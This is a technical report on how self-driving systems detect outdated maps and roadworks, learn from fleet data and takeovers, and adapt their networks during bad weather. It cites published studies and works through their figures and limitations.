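The most accurate version scored 84% in validation and 73% on the real changes in the test set, where guessing would score 50%. It flagged 72% of the changed scenes and left 74% of the unchanged ones unflagged. Lambert and Hays conclude that testing only on fake changes can make performance look much better than it is, and that the detector is far from accurate enough for use in a car.

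Changes are so rare that the detector is less useful than the 73% figure suggests. When the researchers divided the cities into squares 30 metres wide, the fleet entered a changed square about once in 18,124 visits, or once in roughly 540 kilometres of driving. If the detector had the same error rates on every square, it would raise about 4,700 false alarms over that distance and have a 72% chance of flagging the one real change. If the developer required alarms from five cars in a row, about 21 false alarms would remain even if the cars' errors were independent, and the system would catch only one real change in five. The errors probably aren't independent, because a worn crossing that confuses one car is likely to confuse the next. A stricter alarm threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more real changes.

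The rate also varies by city. Over five months, about 7 in every 1,000 squares changed in Pittsburgh, compared with 0.7 in Palo Alto. These figures cover only lane geometry and crossings. Lambert and Hays excluded cones and temporary closures, which are far more frequent in cities, because they think onboard object detectors should handle them.

Another limit of TbV, noted in *Mind the map!*, is that it shows whether a map is out of date but doesn't include the corrected map. *SceneEdited* (2025) provides both outdated and current versions of a city's 3D map, with current images and lidar scans, so developers can test how well software corrects a map as well as how well it detects changes. *RTMap* (2025) combines live mapping, positioning and change detection, and uses the findings from many cars to update the stored map.

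### How one car's finding reaches the fleet

A car can warn the rest of the fleet about a closed road before anyone has corrected the map. Waymo says its cars automatically share a detected change with the operations centre and the other cars "in real time". To update the map itself, the car uploads its data, the mapping team sometimes checks the change, and the company then distributes the new version. Waymo doesn't say how long this takes or how many changes its staff check. *High Definition Map Mapping and Update*, a 2024 survey, says map companies still commonly make updates directly to protect the map's quality.

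HERE waits for several cars to report the same discrepancy before updating its map. If one car reports an object and later cars don't, HERE's software treats the object as temporary. In the company's example, a construction crew had added a second sign below an existing one to divert lorries. Several cars reported the difference, and HERE began distributing an updated map in under 24 hours. This is weak evidence about typical delays today, because it is one favourable case from nine years ago, reported by the company that sells the map.

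Confirmation can be slow on quiet streets. If HERE needed three reports and a suitable car passed every eight hours, the third report would arrive 16 hours after the first. That delay might be acceptable for a repainted line, but a lane coned off in the morning could be open again by then. Sending unconfirmed warnings about closures makes sense because a needless detour does little harm. Permanent edits warrant more careful confirmation because a misplaced lane line could misdirect every car that uses the map. The first car to reach the change gets no warning in either case.

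### Networks that draw the map during the drive

Live mapping could help that first car. *SatMap* (Mazumder et al., 2026) traces how the method developed. An early system, HDMapNet, labelled each cell of a grid viewed from above, then used hand-written rules to join the cells into lines. VectorMapNet predicted each line directly as a series of points, but working one step at a time made it slow.

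MapTR, the basis for many later systems, predicts all the lines at once. The points of a lane divider can be listed from either end, and those of a crossing's outline from any corner, so a network could draw the right shape and still be penalized for listing the points in a different order. MapTR's training avoids this by accepting every equivalent order. *Learning Global Representation from Queries for Vectorized HD Map Construction* (2025) says this makes the shapes more accurate and the training more stable. MapTRv2 adds training tasks, such as estimating depth, and MapTracker carries information over from earlier frames to keep the map consistent.

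The high published scores for these systems came from tests with a serious flaw, which was that many of the test samples were recorded close to training samples. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023), by researchers in Sweden, examined nuScenes and Argoverse 2, the two datasets that most live-mapping researchers use. In nuScenes, 79% of validation samples and 86% of test samples came from within five metres of a training sample. In Argoverse 2, the figures were 45% and 42%.

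These datasets were built mainly to test how well software detects moving objects and predicts their motion, so the recordings were separated by time. That is reasonable for cars, which will have moved by the next visit, but the road will usually be the same. A live-mapping network can therefore recognise a building or a sign and reproduce the layout it learned for that spot.

The researchers divided the data again so that training and test locations did not overlap, then retrained the networks. They measured accuracy as mean average precision (mAP), a score out of 100. A predicted line counts as correct if it is close enough to the true one, and the score averages the results for limits of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 metres. MapTRv2, using cameras alone, scored as follows:

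| Dataset | Original split | New places in the same cities | Other cities or districts |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 72.7 | 26.2 | 21.4 |
| Argoverse 2 | 65.3 | 55.2 | 45.5 |

Across all the networks that output lines, the average drop in new places was more than 35 points on nuScenes and 12 on Argoverse 2. Argoverse 2 covers 17 square kilometres in six cities and nuScenes only about 5 in two, which may explain some of the difference. The last column for nuScenes is an easier test than a new city would be, because the training data still included other districts of Singapore.

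Two further results support the explanation that the networks were remembering places. With the original split, MapTR drew a side road that wasn't visible in any of the images. When the researchers trained MapTRv2 on four times as many frames from the same nuScenes drives, its score rose by up to 24.9 points on the original split but by no more than 0.7 on the new one. The extra frames showed the same streets again, which helped little unless the test used those streets too.

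Other researchers had already seen the problem. Roddick and Cipolla divided nuScenes by neighbourhood, and UniFusion divided it by city. StreamMapNet divided Argoverse 2 by location, though without a separate test set. But most published comparisons continued to use the original splits.

None of these tests used roads that had changed, but their results give reason to worry about such roads. A network that has memorized a junction's layout in training may still draw that layout after a crew has rebuilt the junction. In effect, its weights contain an outdated map that no one can correct with a simple edit. To find out whether this happens, a developer would have to train the network on recordings of a place made before roadworks and test it on recordings of the same place made afterwards.

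### Recognising roadworks

Roadworks are a small part of most driving data. In nuScenes, only 19 driven sequences include them. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) searched almost 6.4 million miles of Waymo's driving logs for rare and difficult scenarios in 11 categories, including construction. After human review, all 11 categories together made up about 0.03% of the data.

*ROADWork Dataset* (Ghosh, Tamburo and colleagues, 2024) contains 7,416 labelled images from 18 US cities, covering more than 5,000 work zones. The Carnegie Mellon team labelled 15 categories of object, including cones, drums, barriers, fences, arrow boards, temporary signs, work vehicles, workers and police officers. They also recorded 360 different sign texts, 62 kinds of sign graphic, and the paths that cars took through the work zones.

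Two general-purpose detectors, which are supposed to find any object that a user names, scored 2.9 and 4.2 out of 100 for average precision, a measure that rewards finding every object and penalises false alarms. A standard detector trained on the ROADWork dataset scored about 30. It also found 411 images of roadworks in another driving dataset, where one of the general detectors had found 32, and a larger share of its finds were correct (85% compared with 52%). Training on images of roadworks helped a great deal, but a score of 30 still leaves many objects undetected or badly outlined.

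The improvement doesn't fully carry over from one city to another. Ghosh and colleagues trained a detector on labelled images from one city and used existing methods to adapt it to others without new labels. It was 5.4 points worse on cones and 20.7 points worse on vertical panels, the upright boards that mark the edge of a work zone, than a detector trained on labelled data from all the cities.

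In Germany, vertical panels matter more than cones. Wullrich, Steinke and Goehring (2026), in *Deep Neural Network Based Roadwork Detection for Autonomous Driving*, found only 89 cones among more than 10,500 labelled objects from their test drives in Berlin, while cones made up 68% of the objects in their adapted version of the US dataset. They trained a detector on the US images first and then on the German ones. It found about 90% of roadwork objects, but some of its false detections could have caused needless braking. Raising the confidence threshold removed nearly all of these but reduced the detection rate for barriers and one type of panel to about 75%. Most of the objects it then missed were far away, so the car would probably detect them as it got closer, but with less distance to react.

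Once the software has detected the objects, it must work out what they mean from how the crew has arranged them. A row of cones across a lane closes it, the same row alongside the lane marks its edge, and a stack of cones on a lorry doesn't affect the car's path. Software by Wullrich and colleagues groups objects by distance. It assigns two vertical panels to the same site if they are no more than 12 metres apart, a limit based on the usual German spacing of 10 metres. If a crew leaves a 14-metre gap, the software may treat one site as two and infer an opening that isn't there.

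*WorkDrive* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that vision-language models, which might interpret these arrangements more flexibly, can detect cones and barriers but still base their plans on familiar cues such as lane markings. The researchers trained a model on written explanations that link the temporary objects to the right driving decision. This reduced its average path error on ROADWork by 9%, and a further stage of training that rewarded consistency reduced it by another 3%. Both gains are modest, and this open-loop average can hide a few dangerous plans.

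The newest datasets fill some of the gaps. Almost all of ROADWork's images show daylight and good weather, whereas *WorkIng* (2026) includes 12.7 kilometres of highway driving at night and 19.3 by day. Its 12,000 labelled frames come from only those 32 kilometres, so many must show the same work zones. *WZPlanner* (2026) provides 228 simulated closed-loop routes through roadworks in different weather, so if a planner misreads the cones, its mistake affects the rest of the drive.

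A worker's instructions can override lane markings and cones. In one ROADWork sequence, a worker holds up a "STOP" sign, then turns it to "SLOW" after a truck passes. The cones and lane markings don't move, but the correct action changes from waiting to driving, so the software has to keep checking the sign. Waymo has had to recall software over both closed lanes and hand signals.

Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer (2025), in *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?*, tested how well general vision-language models interpret traffic gestures without being trained for the task. Some models could interpret some gestures, but none was accurate enough to trust. Their test doesn't show how well a network trained for the task would do. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) cites a review by the testing company TÜV SÜD which found that some commercial robotaxis can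 respond to police gestures. The review examined the companies' procedures for dealing with first responders, so it doesn't establish how often a car would obey a road worker waving it past a red light.

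## Retraining on what the fleet has met

When a car misreads a road worker's sign and its human driver takes over, the recording shows the developer both the car's mistake and the driver's better response. Retraining on such recordings suits mistakes that someone notices and that happen often enough to learn from. Mistakes in rare weather are often both unnoticed and too infrequent for this method.

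### From a recorded mistake to a new version

A fleet records far more video than it can upload, so each car needs triggers, conditions that make it save the seconds around an event. Common triggers are hard braking, a human takeover and a disagreement between two models. Tesla's *Data Provision Disclosure* lists "Safety Event or Fleet Learning" video clips, which can be several megabytes each, among the data its products generate.

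A trigger can also be a small network that recognises one kind of scene. In *How Tesla Continuously and Automatically Improves Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Capability*, the blogger codecompass00 describes classifiers that score the current scene from the driving network's intermediate outputs. If the score passes a threshold, the car uploads the clip, and people review and label it.

A braking threshold for saving clips can work on dry roads but fail on slippery ones. Suppose a developer saves only clips in which the car slows at more than 4 m/s². At a friction coefficient of 0.2, the tyres can manage only about 2 m/s², so a driver could brake as hard as the ice allows and narrowly miss a pedestrian without the system saving a clip. A trigger linked to the anti-lock brakes would probably catch this case.

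In shadow mode, a new model runs on the car's computer and receives live sensor data but doesn't control the car. Other software compares its choices with those of the driver or the current version and saves the clips where they differ. If the driver steers round a flooded lane and the new model plans to go straight through, the developer finds out without the car driving into the water. The comparison doesn't show which choice was better, though, and because it is open-loop, meaning the new model's plan is never carried out, it doesn't show what would have happened if the car had followed that plan.

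Once engineers know about a fault, they search for similar clips. Arrow's *Autonomous vehicle training & Tesla's data engine explained*, an electronics supplier's account, gives the example of a bicycle mounted on a car, which Tesla's network handled badly. Tesla had its fleet look for other scenes with a bicycle on or near a car. Labelling staff sorted the results into real bicycles, bicycles behind a car, bicycles on a roof and none of these. The company could then retrain the network and run it in shadow mode again.

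According to CleanTechnica's *How Tesla's Autopilot Team Refines an Unfathomable Amount of Data* (2021), Elluswamy said the networks needed more training data than Tesla's labellers could handle by hand, so the company was building an automatic labelling pipeline. Labelling software has an advantage over the car because it can use later frames. If the car recognised a pedestrian only at 10 metres, the software can trace her back to the frames in which she was 40 metres away. The newsletter Dynamically Typed reports that the dataset for one Tesla release went through the shadow-mode loop seven times and contained six billion labelled objects in a million ten-second videos. These figures are second-hand and date from 2021.

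Waymo's driverless cars have nobody in the driver's seat to take over, so the company uses a set of AI models called the Critic to search its driving logs. Waymo says these models identify interesting or problematic scenes and give feedback on driving quality. According to *Waymo Safety Methodology*, an outsider's summary by kvynlim, the company then generates better behaviour for the flagged events, trains the driving software on it and tests the result in simulation. Before releasing a safety-relevant update, Waymo applies the same kind of readiness analysis as it did for the original release, with twelve acceptance criteria, according to its *Safe to Deploy* (2025).

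### How small errors take a car off course

Clips recorded while the software is driving are especially useful because recordings of good human driving contain few examples of recovering from the software's own mistakes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes how much harm the lack of such examples can do.

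Suppose a drive has *T* steps and, in situations an expert driver reaches, the network chooses a different action from the expert with probability *ε* per step. Each step gets a penalty from 0 (fine) to 1 (as bad as possible). The network has *T* chances to make its first mistake, which can take the car somewhere unfamiliar and raise the penalty on up to *T* steps. Its expected total penalty therefore exceeds the expert's by at most *T* × *ε* × *T*, or *T*²*ε*. If *ε* = 0.001 and the network makes ten decisions per second, the limit is 10 for a ten-second drive (*T* = 100) and 360, out of a possible 600, for a one-minute drive (*T* = 600).

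This is a worst case, but some tasks come close to it. Ross and colleagues cite one in which each prediction depends on the previous one. With the same *T* and *ε*, their formula for this task gives about 4.7 expected mistakes, whereas 100 independent predictions would give 0.1.

The limit drops to *uTε* if the network has the same small error rate in the situations that its own driving produces. Here *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With *u* = 1, the extra cost is at most 0.1 instead of 10.

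DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is the earlier remedy. It lets the network drive and adds the expert's correct actions to the training data. The developer retrains the network on all the examples after each round and finally keeps the version that does best in validation. In early rounds the expert can do some of the driving, so that a poor network doesn't fill the dataset with situations that a better one would never reach. Ross and colleagues prove a limit of *uTε* plus a constant that doesn't grow with *T*, where *ε* is the error of the best network on all the situations collected. Those situations may be harder than the expert's own, so the improvement in practice could be well short of a hundredfold.

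The value of *u* depends on the road. On dry asphalt, an expert can correct a slight drift in a second or two. On ice, one wrong action may start a skid that no driver can stop. If *u* grows in proportion to *T*, DAgger's theoretical advantage disappears.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) suggests that plain imitation can also do better than the *T*² limit implies. It analyses training with log loss, which penalises the network more heavily the less probability it gave to the expert's action. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the guarantee depends on the number of recorded drives and the range of networks considered, but not on the length of the drive. Real drivers are less consistent, and the result does not help with snow if none of the drives were recorded in it.

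Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game and Super Mario Bros., where crashes are harmless. On a public road, a person can't easily give the correct steering angle at every moment while software is steering. Takeovers are a practical substitute because they show how a human recovers from a situation the software created, but they cover only the mistakes the driver notices.

### Learning from a few takeovers

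Takeover clips are scarce, and some show no fault, because drivers also take over casually. *DRARL* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the clips by cause before using them. Its software searches the seconds before the takeover for the first moment when another road user did something that a model of the driving network's past experience gave almost no chance. For example, a pedestrian might speed up when the model predicted they would yield. If the software finds no such moment, it discards the clip.

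Otherwise, it builds a simulated scene around that moment. In some training runs the pedestrian repeats the recorded behaviour, and in others a behaviour model controls the pedestrian and varies that behaviour. The driving network then trains in these scenes through reinforcement learning.

The researchers analysed 2,843 takeovers of robotaxis in Beijing and Guangzhou. They rebuilt 100 cases of a pedestrian or cyclist rushing across the road and 100 of a car cutting in, using the CARLA driving simulator. They trained on about 5% of each type and tested on all of them:

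| Training method | Crossing: collisions | Crossing: passed | Cut-in: collisions | Cut-in: passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying the recordings | 45% | 55% | 42% | 58% |
| Random starting moment | 12% | 49% | 35% | 50% |
| DRARL | 0% | 82% | 6% | 81% |

A run passes if the car neither collides nor gets stuck. DRARL's car therefore got stuck in 18% of the crossing cases and 13% of the cut-ins, which is safer than a crash but would be a nuisance in service. When the researchers started the training scene at the takeover, the network hardly improved, because the mistake had already happened.

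The sorting step also limits what DRARL can learn. It is designed to discard takeovers that the planner didn't cause, such as those for rubbish on the road that perception had missed, and it correctly set aside 568 of 600 such frames. It could also discard a takeover for a pedestrian hidden by spray, so the developer would need a separate process to pass that clip to the perception team. The method could also miss a coned-off lane, since it looks for odd behaviour by other road users.

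In *DTCCL*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) retrained a planner for driverless buses. They replayed takeovers in simulation and kept 756 cases in which the original planner failed consistently. Their software makes safe variants of each case, for instance by shifting the bus slightly or removing vehicles that don't affect it. It also makes unsafe variants, for instance by adding a braking vehicle ahead. The planner learns to represent a scene similarly to its safe variants and differently from its unsafe ones, and to imitate the human driver's corrections.

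The original planner scored 44.56 out of 100 on a mix of safety, comfort and progress in more than 2,500 past takeover scenarios. Retraining directly on the takeovers raised the score to 51.53, and DTCCL raised it to 69.66. The abstract lists DTCCL's gain over direct retraining as 48.6%, but the published scores give 35%, or 56% over the original planner. Most of the gain came from better progress and longer time margins before a possible collision. The score for avoiding collisions rose only from 94.61 to 96.48. Yang and colleagues don't state how many training cases were among the test scenarios, so some of the improvement may be on cases the planner had already been trained on.

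*Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes SAGE, a system that initiates human takeovers itself, whereas DRARL and DTCCL rely on a human to do so. SAGE uses a set of models to predict the next few steps. It combines the predicted chance of a safety violation, *c*, with the models' uncertainty, *σ*, into a risk score, *F* = *βc* + (1 − *β*)*σ*, where *β* sets the balance between them. If *F* exceeds a threshold, an expert takes control, and the system learns from the expert's actions. The threshold falls when the models' recent predictions have been poor, so the expert takes over sooner in unfamiliar places. A penalty also discourages updates that raise the risk score.

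The researchers trained SAGE on 400 scenarios from Waymo's recordings and tested it on 100 others. When they made the surrounding traffic dangerous, SAGE collided in 13.2% of test runs, compared with 43.8% for a standard reinforcement-learning method. In unaltered traffic, the figures were 8.8% and 21.2%. SAGE reached its goal in all 20 trials of each of four "real-world" tasks, but these tasks used an indoor robot moving at about 0.4 metres per second, so they are very weak evidence about cars.

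SAGE also depends on a competent expert. In one simulated test, the researchers switched the car to a new route, and SAGE recovered faster than the other methods. But its expert was a network already trained on that route. A fleet in its first ice storm may have no such expert. Hu and colleagues also warn that the risk score may be unreliable when the sensors are badly degraded, which is when it would matter most in bad weather.

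### What more driving data buys

Developers could also collect more driving data. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured the effect at Waymo using 447,000 hours (5.6 million miles) of driving by human safety drivers. They trained 84 models of different sizes to predict the movements of the car and other road users over the next 11 seconds.

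Prediction error fell as a power law of the computing power used for training, so each tenfold increase in computing power cut the error by a similar proportion. The best use of ten times the computing power was a model about 4.3 times as large trained on about 2.8 times as many examples. For a given computing power, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model. The researchers suggest that driving models need more data to capture less common behaviour.

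Failures in closed-loop simulation fell along a similar curve. This is compatible with the earlier finding that open-loop and closed-loop tests can rank planners differently, because those comparisons involved different designs, while the Waymo team varied only the scale of one. They counted a run as a failure if the model caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver. The count therefore covers more than crashes, and could include runs in which the model sensibly slowed down.

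The curve for prediction error also flattened slightly at the largest scales. Baniodeh and colleagues say that the error may be approaching a floor set by the unpredictability of traffic, or that the flattening may come from repeated passes through a limited dataset. The models may also have lacked information, because they received positions and speeds from the perception system instead of camera images. For the same reason, the study can't show whether more data would help a network detect objects through rain.

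Later studies of end-to-end planners had similar results. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) summarises work by Naumann and colleagues that found roughly log-linear gains, meaning each doubling of the data adds about the same improvement. If going from one million to two million miles gains a point, the next point takes two million more miles and the one after that four million. The gains also depend on the planner's design. In *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026), planners that output a single best path showed diminishing returns, while a diffusion planner, which generates paths by gradually refining random noise, kept improving up to the largest dataset tested. With little data, the single-path design was slightly better.

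These averages reveal little about rare events. If an event happens once in 10 million miles, a fleet that drives 100 million miles will encounter it about ten times, though anything from four to 17 would be unsurprising. If the triggers catch half of those encounters, the developer has five clips, and keeping two for testing leaves three for training. Waymo's 5.6 million miles would more likely than not include no such event. If 1% of the fleet's driving is in snow and the event is equally common there, the developer can expect one snowy example per billion miles.

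Even when the clip exists, it is a tiny part of the training data. In the Waymo study, a 30-second recording supplied about nine examples out of 541 million, too few to have much effect unless the developer gives them extra weight. Developers can also make variations of a clip, as DRARL and DTCCL do, or create events in simulation.

Choosing data carefully also helps. Zheng and colleagues found in *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) that adding rare scenarios worked better than sampling at random. In *Scaling-Aware Data Selection for End-to-End Autonomous Driving Systems*, Dimlioglu, Chang and colleagues (2026) divide the data into groups, estimate how much each group improves each driving measure, and keep adding data from the group they expect to help most. Their planner beat those trained with other selection methods while using up to 80% less data. But the method needs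 enough clips in a group to estimate a trend, which would be hard with only ten.

### What the software forgets

Retraining a network on new conditions can make it worse in old ones, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. The network uses the same weights for dry roads and snow. If a developer retrains it only on snow, each adjustment to those weights reduces the error on snow without accounting for the damage to driving on dry roads.

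One remedy is replay, which mixes old recordings into the new training data so that training also minimises the error on dry roads. The developer has to store those recordings and choose which to reuse. Another remedy is to penalise changes to the network's weights by minimising *L*(*θ*) + *λ*‖*θ* − *θ*_old‖², where *L* is the error on the new data, *θ* the weights, *θ*_old their previous values and *λ* the strength of the penalty. The network forgets how to drive on dry roads if *λ* is too small, and hardly learns to drive in snow if it is too large. DTCCL uses a related penalty that limits how far the new planner departs from the old one.

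Dun, Zhao and colleagues apply replay to weather in *End-to-end replay-based trajectory planning for autonomous vehicles under multi-weather scenarios* (2026). Their system selects stored examples from different conditions so that what the planner learns in one can help in another. They tested it in the CARLA simulator, so its value in real snow is uncertain. There seem to be few published figures on how much a driving network forgets about one kind of weather when it trains on another.

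The bus study measured a side effect of retraining. When Yang and colleagues trained their planner on takeovers and safe variants but left out the comparison with unsafe ones, its score for time margins rose from 42.87 to 60.72, while its score for staying on the drivable area fell from 98.64 to 92.22. The altered training scenes, rather than forgetting, may have caused the drop. A developer who looked only at time margins would have missed it. All the test scenarios were past takeovers, so the scores don't show whether the buses got worse at ordinary driving.

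Even slight forgetting can outweigh a large improvement in rare weather. For example, a network might fail in 1 of every 1,000 dry scenes and 2 of every 1,000 snowy ones. If retraining halves the snow failures but raises the dry rate to 1.2 per 1,000, and 99% of the driving is dry, total failures rise by about 19%. To notice this, the developer has to test every new version separately in each kind of weather, including the kinds the update wasn't meant to address.

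### Mistakes that leave no clip

Fleet data can correct only the mistakes that set off a trigger. Suppose a car in heavy rain fails to detect a cyclist and passes 40 centimetres from her. The car doesn't brake, and the driver doesn't take over because he hasn't seen her either. A new model running in shadow mode, trained on much the same data, may also miss her. The two models' outputs then match, so the car saves nothing and the developer has no record of the near miss.

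An automated reviewer can share the same weakness. Waymo says that one foundation model underlies its driver, its simulator and its Critic, so a scene that causes errors in the driver might also cause errors in the Critic. Independent evidence would help, such as data from an extra sensor that the driving network doesn't use, fitted to some of the cars.

Developers can also review random clips that no trigger selected, but this finds only fairly common mistakes. At 30 mph, 10,000 ten-second clips cover about 830 miles. If a silent mistake happens once in 10,000 miles, the sample has only about an 8% chance of including one, and the reviewer still has to spot it.

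Operating limits leave another gap in the fleet's data. A driverless service that suspends rides in snow records almost no snow driving, however many miles its cars cover. To collect that data, its developer has to send out cars with human drivers, and those recordings show how people handle snow but not the mistakes the software would make.

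## Adapting inside the car while it drives

Once a car is driving into its first ice storm, it is too late to retrain its network, but the car can still measure how slippery the road is and slow down without changing the network's weights. Some researchers also change a few of the weights during the drive. This recovers part of the performance lost in bad conditions, but the car then runs an untested network.

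### Adapting with fixed weights

A braking wheel turns slightly more slowly than a freely rolling wheel would at the same car speed. Engineers measure the difference as slip, (*v* − *ωr*)/*v*, where *v* is the car's speed, *ω* the wheel's rotation rate and *r* its radius. Braking force rises with slip until the tyre reaches its grip limit, after which slip grows quickly but force does not. If the car reaches this limit while slowing at 2 m/s², the software can infer a friction coefficient of about 0.2 (2 divided by gravitational acceleration, 9.81 m/s²).

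Gentle braking gives much less information, because slowing at 1 m/s² without much slip shows only that the friction coefficient is at least 0.1, which is true of almost any road. The software may therefore not detect ice from the wheels until the car needs to stop. A camera can recognise snow or ice before the wheels reach it, though a thin layer of clear ice can look like wet asphalt. The software can make an early guess from the camera and correct it using the wheels. The estimate then sets the car's top speed, as in the earlier table.

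Waymo claims that its cars do something like this. According to its October 2025 blog post *Creating an all-weather Driver*, the software can tell snow, slush, ice and normal road surface apart, and automatically adjusts speed, acceleration and braking when it detects lower traction. Each car also shares the weather data it gathers with the rest of the fleet in the city. Waymo reports tens of thousands of miles of driving in snowy conditions, compared with more than 100 million driverless miles overall.

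The post doesn't explain how the cars measure grip, how large the errors are, how much the cars slow down, or whether any weights change on board. A network with fixed weights could do everything the post describes, and Waymo's phrase "consistent and thoroughly tested" fits fixed weights better than changing ones.

Software can also change how much it relies on each sensor. Suppose the camera measures the distance to a stopped car as 50 metres, with a typical error of 2 metres, and the radar measures it as 53 metres, with a typical error of 1 metre. If the errors are independent, the best combined estimate weights each reading by one over the square of its typical error. The camera gets 20% of the weight, and the estimate is 52.4 metres. If fog raises the camera's typical error to 6 metres, its weight falls to about 3% and the estimate moves to 52.9 metres. The formula stays the same, but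 it needs realistic error figures. If the software doesn't detect mud on the lens, it will keep giving the camera 20% of the weight.

A planner can also take recent history as an input. If it commanded a deceleration of 3 m/s² a moment ago and the car slowed at only 1.5, a network trained on many surfaces could respond by leaving longer gaps. The nearest published tests vary the vehicle instead of the road. In *MVAdapt*, Oh and Park (2026) moved a planner trained on one simulated car to 31 unfamiliar vehicles, where its average driving score was 28.8 out of 100. They then added a module that takes the vehicle's size, mass and drivetrain as inputs, and trained it on 27 vehicles while keeping the scene-reading part of the network frozen. The average score on unfamiliar vehicles rose to 63.0. This supports the idea of adapting a planner through extra inputs, but Oh and Park supplied the vehicle's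 properties in advance, whereas a car in a storm has to estimate the road's grip.

The software may have to change its plan as well as how hard it brakes. In *Vehicle Dynamics Embedded World Models for Autonomous Driving*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2025) found in simulation that adjusting the control outputs was not enough when a vehicle's response changed drastically. They model the car's response separately from the surrounding traffic, and assume that a change in the car's response does not affect how the traffic behaves. That assumption is reasonable when the car is carrying a heavy load, but ice also changes how the other cars move.

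### Entropy minimisation

Test-time adaptation changes weights without correct answers to learn from, so it needs a substitute that the car can calculate. *Tent* (2020) used entropy, a measure of how uncertain a prediction is. If the network gives class *c* the probability *p_c*, the entropy is *H* = −Σ *p_c* log *p_c*, which depends only on the network's own predictions. After each batch of images, the software adjusts some weights to reduce *H*.

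With two classes, "pedestrian" with probability *p* and "no pedestrian" with probability 1 − *p*, the entropy is −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*). It is 0.69 at *p* = 0.5, 0.33 at *p* = 0.9 and zero when the network is certain. Suppose that fog cuts the score of a real pedestrian from 0.9 to 0.6. An update that reduces the entropy of this prediction alone will push the score back towards 1, which is correct. But if the fog cuts the score to 0.4, the same method pushes it towards 0, because the entropy is as low at 0.1 as at 0.9, and the network becomes more confident that nobody is there.

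Entropy minimisation often works anyway. Image classifiers tend to be more accurate when they are more confident, but *The Entropy Enigma* (2024) finds that this only partly explains why the method works. When the researchers removed every image that a classifier initially got right, the method still worked about as well. They found that adaptation gathers the images into clusters near the averages of the classes from training, so an image that was misclassified at first can end up in the right group.

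Clustering can also make errors worse. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026), a study of medical images, found that a distribution shift can merge the clusters of different classes before adaptation begins. Entropy minimisation then reinforces the wrong grouping. If fog caused a driving network to group pedestrians with signposts, adaptation could make it classify both as signposts with higher confidence.

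In the worst case, the network stops distinguishing between inputs. *ZeroSiam* (2025) points out that a network can minimise entropy by giving near-certain but meaningless outputs for every image. *COME* (2024) observed this in tests of Tent, which ended up giving one class an extremely high probability. A car's object detector could reach the lowest possible entropy by scoring every candidate object at zero, and the planner would then treat the road as empty. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (2023) guards against this collapse by restoring the original weights when the average entropy becomes suspiciously low.

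### How P²-TTA works

Fang and colleagues, whose weather tests were used earlier to compare planners, developed a method called P²-TTA (Perception–Planning Test-Time Adaptation) that checks the car's motion as well as the network's confidence. For each new frame, the software calculates a joint loss, *L* = *L*_perception + *λL*_planning, where *λ* is normally 1. The perception loss is the average entropy of the network's detection scores. The planning loss is the squared distance between the car's actual position and the position the planner predicted from the previous frame. If the planner predicted that the car would move 5.0 metres and it moved 4.6, the planning loss is 0.4², or 0.16.

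The software then works out how to reduce the joint loss by changing only the LayerNorm parameters. A LayerNorm step rescales a set of intermediate values in the network to a standard mean and spread, then multiplies each value by one learned weight and adds another. If fog has weakened some of those values, new multipliers and offsets may partly restore them while the rest of the network stays the same. (For ST-P3, the researchers adapted a similar step called BatchNorm.)

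P²-TTA changes 30,208 of UniAD's approximately 132 million weights. Fang and colleagues report that it changes an average of 0.11% of the weights across six planners, but their counts give about 0.011%. They appear to have reported a per-thousand figure as a percentage.

Before using the new weights, the software clips each adjustable weight to within 0.005 of its moving average, which combines 80% of the old average with 20% of the weight's latest value. If a weight and its average start at 1.000 and the update proposes 1.010, the software cuts the weight to 1.005. The average then moves to 1.001, so the next update can raise the weight to at most 1.006.

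Finally, the software recalculates the planning loss with the clipped weights. If the loss is lower than with the old weights, it uses the clipped weights for the next plan. Otherwise, it restores the old ones. Adaptation took an average of 19.9 milliseconds per frame, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 28 centimetres. The researchers timed it on data-centre processors, so a car's computer might need longer.

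### How much harm remains

Fang and colleagues measure the benefit as a recovery rate, the share of the damage that adaptation undoes. For measures where lower is better, it is (corrupted − adapted)/(corrupted − clean). With heavy noise on the images, UniAD's path error rose from 0.94 to 1.38 metres, and adaptation reduced it to 1.25. That recovers 0.13 of the lost 0.44 metres, or about 30%. The averages for six planners were as follows:

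| Condition | Lost path accuracy recovered | Added collisions avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy image noise | 36.4% | 30.0% |
| Fog | 57.6% | 23.3% |
| Snow | 26.0% | 19.9% |
| Brightness | 24.7% | 32.2% |
| Position errors and motion blur | 22.0% | 30.4% |

On average, 70% of the collisions added by noise and 80% of those added by snow remained after adaptation. UniAD's collision rate in snow fell from 0.97% to 0.84%, still almost three times its clean rate of 0.29%. The 36.4% average recovery in path accuracy overstates the typical gain because one planner, CoIRL-AD, recovered 94.8% of a loss of only about two centimetres. The other five averaged 24.7%.

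The gains were smaller on NAVSIM, which uses the Predictive Driver Model Score, PDMS = NC × DAC × (5TTC + 2C + 5EP)/12. NC is the score for avoiding at-fault collisions, DAC for staying on the drivable area, TTC for the time margin before a possible collision, C for comfort and EP for progress. Because NC and DAC multiply the other terms, a high comfort score can't make up for an at-fault collision.

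With heavy noise, adaptation recovered an average of 9.3% of the PDMS that seven planners had lost. DiffusionDrive's score, for instance, fell from 88.0 to 78.1, and adaptation raised it to 78.9. The test allows only one update before each plan, which may explain some of the difference from the nuScenes results, where updates accumulate over a scene.

### Differences between the tests and a real drive

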